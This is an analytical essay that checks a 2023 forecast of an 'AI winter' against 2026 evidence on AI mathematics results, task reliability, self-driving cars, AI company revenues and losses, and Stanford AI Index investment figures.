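In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős made in 1946. Erdős had asked how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, for a given number of points, and he guessed that the maximum grows only slightly faster than the number of points. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (May 2026). The model cannot have copied the answer from its training data, because nobody had found it in 80 years.

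By July 2026 the AI model Fable had also helped to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three or more dimensions. The conjecture says that if a map built from polynomials passes a certain simple test, another such map can always reverse it. The mathematician Terence Tao wrote in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026) that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify but highly unlikely to be found by brute force. This makes it less convincing to object that a computer may find a counterexample by trying enormous numbers of candidates, which takes speed more than ideas.

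These results clearly go beyond repeating familiar material. Whether they meet Grunewald's standard depends on how seriously one takes his comparison with Romantic music. Settling a famous question in an established branch of mathematics takes more than writing another piece in a known style, but founding a new branch would be closer to what Beethoven and Schubert did. Grunewald thought investment might continue even without such generalisation, so this doubt adds little to the chance of a winter.

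### Reliability

Eden argued that systems that are right 99% of the time cannot do the most valuable work. Grunewald replied that people judge AI by its newest abilities, which are always its least reliable, and stop noticing an ability as it becomes dependable. He quoted John McCarthy's complaint that "as soon as it works, no one calls it AI anymore."

Grunewald's example was sorting lists of single-digit numbers. About two years earlier, a researcher who writes as janus had given 32 worked examples to GPT-3 and then asked it to sort new lists. It sorted 10 of 50 lists of five numbers and none of 50 lists of ten. With a prompt that looked like computer code, it sorted 38 of 50 lists of five and 2 of 50 lists of ten. Grunewald gave ChatGPT five lists of ten numbers, without any examples, and it sorted them all. When he put five such lists into a single request, it sorted four correctly.

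The improvement is obvious, but five lists are too few to show much about the reliability Eden had in mind. A system that sorts a list correctly 55% of the time would still get all five right about one time in twenty. Grunewald would have needed thousands of lists to tell 99% reliability from 99.9%.

METR's measurements of task length are more relevant. METR times how long skilled people need for various tasks, mostly in software, and then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR reported a length of about an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, or about 15 minutes when they required success 80% of the time. Both lengths had been doubling roughly every seven months across successive models.

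By 2026, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, METR had found that Claude Mythos Preview could work for at least 16 hours, close to the longest time METR could measure without new tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that these abilities are becoming harder to measure.

These figures can be roughly converted into Eden's nines. If a model is equally likely to fail at every moment of a task and completes 16-hour tasks half the time, it would complete 5-hour tasks 80% of the time, 14-minute tasks 99% of the time, and 80-second tasks 99.9% of the time. The assumption of a constant failure rate is slightly generous. It implies that Claude 3.7 Sonnet would complete 19-minute tasks 80% of the time, but the measured length was 15 minutes. Under this assumption, Claude 3.7 Sonnet would have reached 99% only on tasks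 shorter than a minute.

Tasks that were at the frontier in early 2025 had become routine by 2026, as Grunewald said they would. But systems were still 99.9% reliable only on very short tasks, so Eden's objection holds for longer tasks when nobody checks the result.

Results on factual questions support Eden more. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often a model guesses when it does not know the answer. The firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59% of the questions it could not answer correctly. Its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) gives 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for the earlier Gemini 4 Argon.

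These figures leave out the questions a model gets right, so they are not overall error rates. They do show that more capable models are not automatically more reliable. Two of the strongest models available guessed at least half the time when they did not know the answer, and Carbon guessed more often than its predecessor. But Carbon led the firm's overall ranking when its 11% figure appeared, so a model can be very capable without guessing so much. Developers seem to have some control over this kind of failure.

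### Self-driving cars

Self-driving cars were Eden's main example of AI that is never quite ready. Grunewald attributed the delay to the many subtasks involved in driving. A car must handle almost all of them well because failing at one can cause a crash. A few are much harder than the rest, so engineers can solve nine-tenths of the problem quickly and then seem almost finished for years.

Grunewald counted the disappointment over self-driving cars as only a minor reason to expect a winter. Much of what language models do is complex but not dangerous, so people will use a model that sometimes fails, but few would ride in a car that did. He also doubted that the disappointment had driven investors away, since companies developing self-driving cars had raised more than $12 billion in 2021. That figure covers only one year and doesn't show what investors did next, and he admitted that he had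 not found great data.

By November 2026, Waymo's driverless cars were giving more than half a million rides a week in American cities. They were driving on streets full of other people, which Eden had contrasted with a few cones in an open desert. Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026) that Waymo had analysed more than 270 million driverless miles through June and found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

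The failures that remain fit Grunewald's explanation. On 11 November California barred Waymo from freeways after several of its cars had entered a stretch closed for construction and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt, and it then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. By the end of the month it had also issued two safety recalls, and Carscoops reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (November 2026) that one still had no fix. A car can drive for a very long time without meeting a closed freeway. Waymo's record on injuries suggests that a driving system can be safer than people before it has learned every subtask, although regulators may still keep it off the roads where the subtasks it hasn't learned matter most.

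## Profits, investment and what counts as a winter

Better AI keeps investors interested only if it makes money. In *The Prospect of an AI Winter*, Grunewald forecast that chatbots would soon be profitable and that their answers would become as cheap as a web search. The profit forecast has come only partly true, and late, while the cost forecast came true early.

### Profits

Grunewald expected ChatGPT, Bing's chatbot and the leading image generators to be profitable within one to two years, if they weren't already. Demand looked strong, since ChatGPT had reportedly reached 100 million monthly users two months after launch, compared with about 450 million for Twitter at the time. He used an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that ChatGPT's hardware cost $700,000 a day to run. He assumed 13 million active users, which gives a cost of about 5 cents per user per day, or $1.60 a month,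 compared with the $20 a month charged for ChatGPT Plus.

This comparison makes ChatGPT's finances look better than they were, because most of its users paid nothing. At $700,000 a day, the hardware cost about $21 million a month, so OpenAI needed just over a million subscribers, or 8% of the 13 million users, to cover it. The hardware cost $255 million a year, and OpenAI apparently expected revenue of $200 million in 2023 and $1 billion in 2024. On these figures, ChatGPT would have begun to cover its running costs in 2024.

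Grunewald guessed that hardware cost about ten times as much as salaries, marketing and other operating costs, but his calculation left out research and training. A company can make money on every answer it sells and still lose money overall if it spends more than that profit on developing its next model.

OpenAI earned far more revenue than it had expected and still lost money. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* cites OpenAI's 2025 results, which the journalist Ed Zitron made public: revenue of $13.07 billion, costs of $34 billion and an operating loss of $20.92 billion. In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI's revenue reached $10 billion, almost three times that of a year earlier, according to Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*. Its adjusted operating loss rose from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion, so it spent about $2.09 for every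 dollar of revenue, down from $2.50 in the second quarter.

Anthropic has come much closer to making a profit. Its revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was more than $11.5 billion, up from $787 million a year earlier (Lipschultz and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic revenue surges to over $11.5 billion in second quarter*). It made an operating profit of $974 million, its first. In the third quarter, revenue rose to $17 billion, but Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million. The company attributed the loss mainly to $5 billion of computing rented at short notice and $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Without the donation charges, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

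Anthropic also reported a net loss of about $80 billion for the first half of the year, but this is a poor measure of how its business performed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, explains that the company had to revalue notes that convert into shares as its value rose. Its cash flow was positive $3.9 billion over the same six months.

Operating profit is calculated after subtracting research and training costs, so Anthropic's products must have brought in more than they cost to run in the second quarter. If "profitable" means that a leading company covers all its costs, Grunewald was right about Anthropic but about a year late, and he is still wrong about OpenAI. If it means only that a product covers its running costs, he may have been right on time, though the date can't be determined from company-wide results.

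The revenue is stronger evidence against Eden's view that AI suited only cheap, unimportant work. Companies do not usually spend over $1 million a year on unimportant work, and by September 2026 Anthropic had more than 1,900 customers that had each brought in more than that in the previous twelve months.

Grunewald was less hopeful about companies that build products on top of other companies' models. He thought it fairly likely, at perhaps more than 30%, that investors were overrating them, and gave the example of Character.AI, a chatbot company valued at $1 billion. He did not expect their failure to cause a winter, because it would come from more general AI systems making them obsolete. Investors have since become keener on such companies, though high valuations do not prove the investors right. Anysphere, which sells the coding assistant Cursor, raised $2.3 billion in November 2025 at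 a valuation of $29.3 billion, according to the *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI.

### The cost of an answer

Eden had ruled out web search as a market because a ChatGPT query cost 3 to 5 times as much as a Google search. Grunewald replied that better hardware would close the gap by itself. He assumed that performance per dollar doubles every 2.1 years. At that rate, a threefold gap closes in 3.3 years (1.6 doublings) and a fivefold gap in 4.9 years (2.3 doublings). He rounded this to 3–6 years, or between 2026 and 2029. The tenfold gap estimated on the *All-In* podcast would have taken seven years to close.

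The forecast covered only models about as good as GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT. It assumed that the methods for running them would not improve and that search would not get much cheaper.

Prices fell much faster than that. The 2025 edition of Stanford HAI's report found that the price of matching GPT-3.5 on a test of general knowledge dropped from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to 7 cents in October 2024. OpenAI had already cut its price to $2 on 1 March 2023, before the essay, but the drop from $2 to 7 cents was still 29-fold in 19 months. At Grunewald's rate, better hardware would have lowered the price by only about 40% in that time, so most of the drop must have come from other sources, such as smaller models that performed as well as older, larger ones.

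Some developers may have sold below cost to win customers, so prices may understate costs. But the discounts would have to be very large for a fivefold gap to remain after a 29-fold fall in price. The forecast very probably came true by late 2024, at least a year early.

Search has mattered less to the business than either man expected. OpenAI began showing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026, and by August they were on course to bring in $1 billion a year, according to *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026). That is about 2% of OpenAI's total revenue, which had reached an annual rate of $50 billion by the end of September. Falling prices also hurt sellers, with price cuts and discounts taking about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan,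 2026).

### The dispute over the definition

Several readers accepted most of Grunewald's argument about AI but still thought 5% was too low for the event he had defined. A commenter called titotal guessed that the end of the dot-com bubble would have met the definition, although internet use kept growing and nobody calls 2002–2010 an "internet winter". titotal put the chance of a 50% drawdown above 30%, but expected people to feel that calling it a winter was unfair. titotal thought an "AI autumn" was more likely, with steady investment and wide use but slower advances and less hype.

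NickLaing thought the chance was "way higher than 30%", because investment rises and falls with the economy. A global recession could cut AI spending heavily while development continued at nearly the same pace. MaxRa suggested that TAI itself might disrupt funding, which could also halve it without any disappointment in AI.

Grunewald agreed that the test was permissive and that investment could halve without "a real winter worthy of the name". He had chosen it to be fair to Eden and to show that a winter was unlikely even on a generous definition, and he said he should have made this clearer. He added that many critics elsewhere had thought him too ready to expect a winter.

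A low forecast is more impressive when the criteria for a winter are easy to meet, but only if the forecaster has allowed for all the extra ways of meeting them. Grunewald's essay is mostly about whether AI would stop improving. It mentions severe recessions only in passing and does not discuss the ordinary cycle that NickLaing had in mind.

Grunewald's footnote shows how common large falls are, listing drops of 49% in corporate AI investment from 2014 to 2015, 48% in private investment in cryptocurrency companies from 2018 to 2019, and 24% in solar energy from 2011 to 2013. The first two are so close to 50% that a small difference in measurement could make either count as a winter.

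### Testing it on the AI Index

Stanford HAI's series on global corporate investment in AI is a natural way to check the forecast. It adds up private investment, acquisitions, purchases of minority stakes and public offerings. These figures are from the 2026 edition.

| Year | Investment | Change from previous year | Fall from 2021 peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $360.7 billion | +63% | – |
| 2022 | $253.3 billion | −30% | 30% |
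| 2023 | $201.0 billion | −21% | 44% |
| 2024 | $253.0 billion | +26% | 30% |
| 2025 | $581.7 billion | +130% | new peak |

By this measure, AI came close to a winter in the years when OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4. A further drop of about $21 billion in 2023 investment would have completed a 50% drawdown. Microsoft's purchase of Nuance, a speech recognition company, was alone worth $19.8 billion.

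Most of the fall was in acquisitions, which dropped by 53% between 2021 and 2023. Private investment, which funds companies' work more directly, dropped by 28%. Money paid for an acquisition goes to the previous owners, so a fall in acquisitions doesn't necessarily leave AI developers with less to spend.

A fall by half from the 2025 total would count as a winter, but investment would still be $291 billion, higher than in any year before 2025 except 2021. A return to the 2024 level, which nobody thought of as a winter, would be a 57% fall.

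Public offerings make such a fall more likely. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic had raised $141 billion in total by October 2026, about a quarter of the series' total for 2025. When companies this large sell shares to the public, that year's total jumps, and the next year can look like a collapse even if investors have not lost interest.

Three parts of the definition remain unclear:

- **The period of the fall.** Grunewald's solar example spans two years. If longer falls like that count, the fall to 2023 was 44%. If only falls from one year to the next count, the largest was 30%.
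- **The kind of investment.** Deals and capital expenditure can move in opposite directions. Capital expenditure by the big cloud companies more than doubled after ChatGPT's release, so it shows nothing like the slump in deals.
- **The deadline.** "By 2030" could mean before 2030 begins or before it ends. If it includes 2030, the forecast covers one more year in which investment could halve.

The 49% fall in investment that Grunewald reports for 2014–2015 does not appear in the 2026 edition, which shows investment rising by a third that year. The figure almost certainly comes from Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2022* (2022), which shows a 48.6% drop, from $29.2 billion to $15.0 billion. The next edition, Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023* (2023), came out a week after the essay and replaced the fall with a rise.

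| Investment in | 2022 edition | 2023 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $29.2 billion | $19.0 billion | $19.0 billion |
| 2015 | $15.0 billion | $25.4 billion | $25.4 billion |
| 2021 | $176.5 billion | $276.1 billion | $360.7 billion |
| 2022 | – | $189.6 billion | $253.3 billion |

Stanford HAI explained that its data supplier, NetBase Quid, keeps adding companies to its database, which raises the totals for some past years. This could explain why the 2021 total has doubled since the 2022 edition, but not why the 2014 total shrank by a third. Revisions this large matter more than the difference between a 44% fall and a 50% one. Anyone settling the forecast in 2031 will have to choose which edition's figures to use, as well as which definition.

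### The case for a contraction

By late 2026 investors had more reason to worry than at any time since the essay. Capital expenditure was at a record high, and most of the large cloud companies had negative free cash flow, meaning they were spending more than their businesses brought in. Such a company depends on its reserves or on lenders and shareholders, who can stop funding it.

In October, OpenAI reported revenue at an annual rate of about $50 billion, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month before, according to Landymore. The gap fuelled talk of a bubble. Such doubts can make it harder for companies to raise money, but they are not themselves a fall in investment.

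Anthropic's commitments show how a contraction might spread. The company has promised to spend about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure, which is 13 times its revenue at the third-quarter rate. Its customers can leave at any time, as Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. If they did, Anthropic would struggle to pay its suppliers, who are building data centres partly because of those commitments.

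The commitments would come to about $45 billion a year if spread evenly over the two decades that Rijo gives for them, and Anthropic's current revenue would cover that. But Williams (2026), in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*, expects the next couple of years to be harder, and thinks annual revenue must reach hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup the spending. Growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, and Williams thinks demand for Anthropic's products may be close to saturation.

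One later forecast gave an 80% or higher chance of both a large cut in AI investment and a crash in AI companies' shares within five years. Both needed to last only three months, so the forecast could come true without annual investment falling by half. It also relied on the big AI developers making no profit, which was a stronger argument before Anthropic's second quarter.

### The case against

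Growth of 47% in three months is slow for Anthropic but fast by other standards. If it continued, revenue would more than quadruple in a year and pass an annual rate of $200 billion by the middle of 2027. At 10% a quarter, Anthropic would need almost three years to reach that rate. The next few quarters of revenue will therefore mostly determine whether the commitments look prudent or reckless. Meanwhile, OpenAI's growth has sped up, from 18% in the second quarter to almost 50% in the third.

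Anthropic also has enough money to get through some bad quarters. According to Nolan, it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. Its adjusted operating margin, which excludes share-based pay and the donation charges, was 15%. OpenAI is weaker, and its failure would hurt its suppliers and frighten investors in other companies.

Anthropic's third-quarter loss is a further reason to doubt that a contraction is near, because the company lost money by paying high prices for computing at short notice. Those prices suggest that developers still want more computing than the cloud companies can supply. In a glut, computing would be cheap and suppliers would be looking for customers, as the makers of Lisp machines were in the late 1980s.

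Political opposition could reduce investment even while that demand lasts. Futurism, which published Landymore's article, described an "overwhelming rebuke" to data centres from voters. If governments stopped companies from building, capital expenditure could fall sharply while existing data centres became more valuable and investors kept buying shares in AI developers. Whether this counted as a winter under Grunewald's definition would then depend on which kind of investment was measured.
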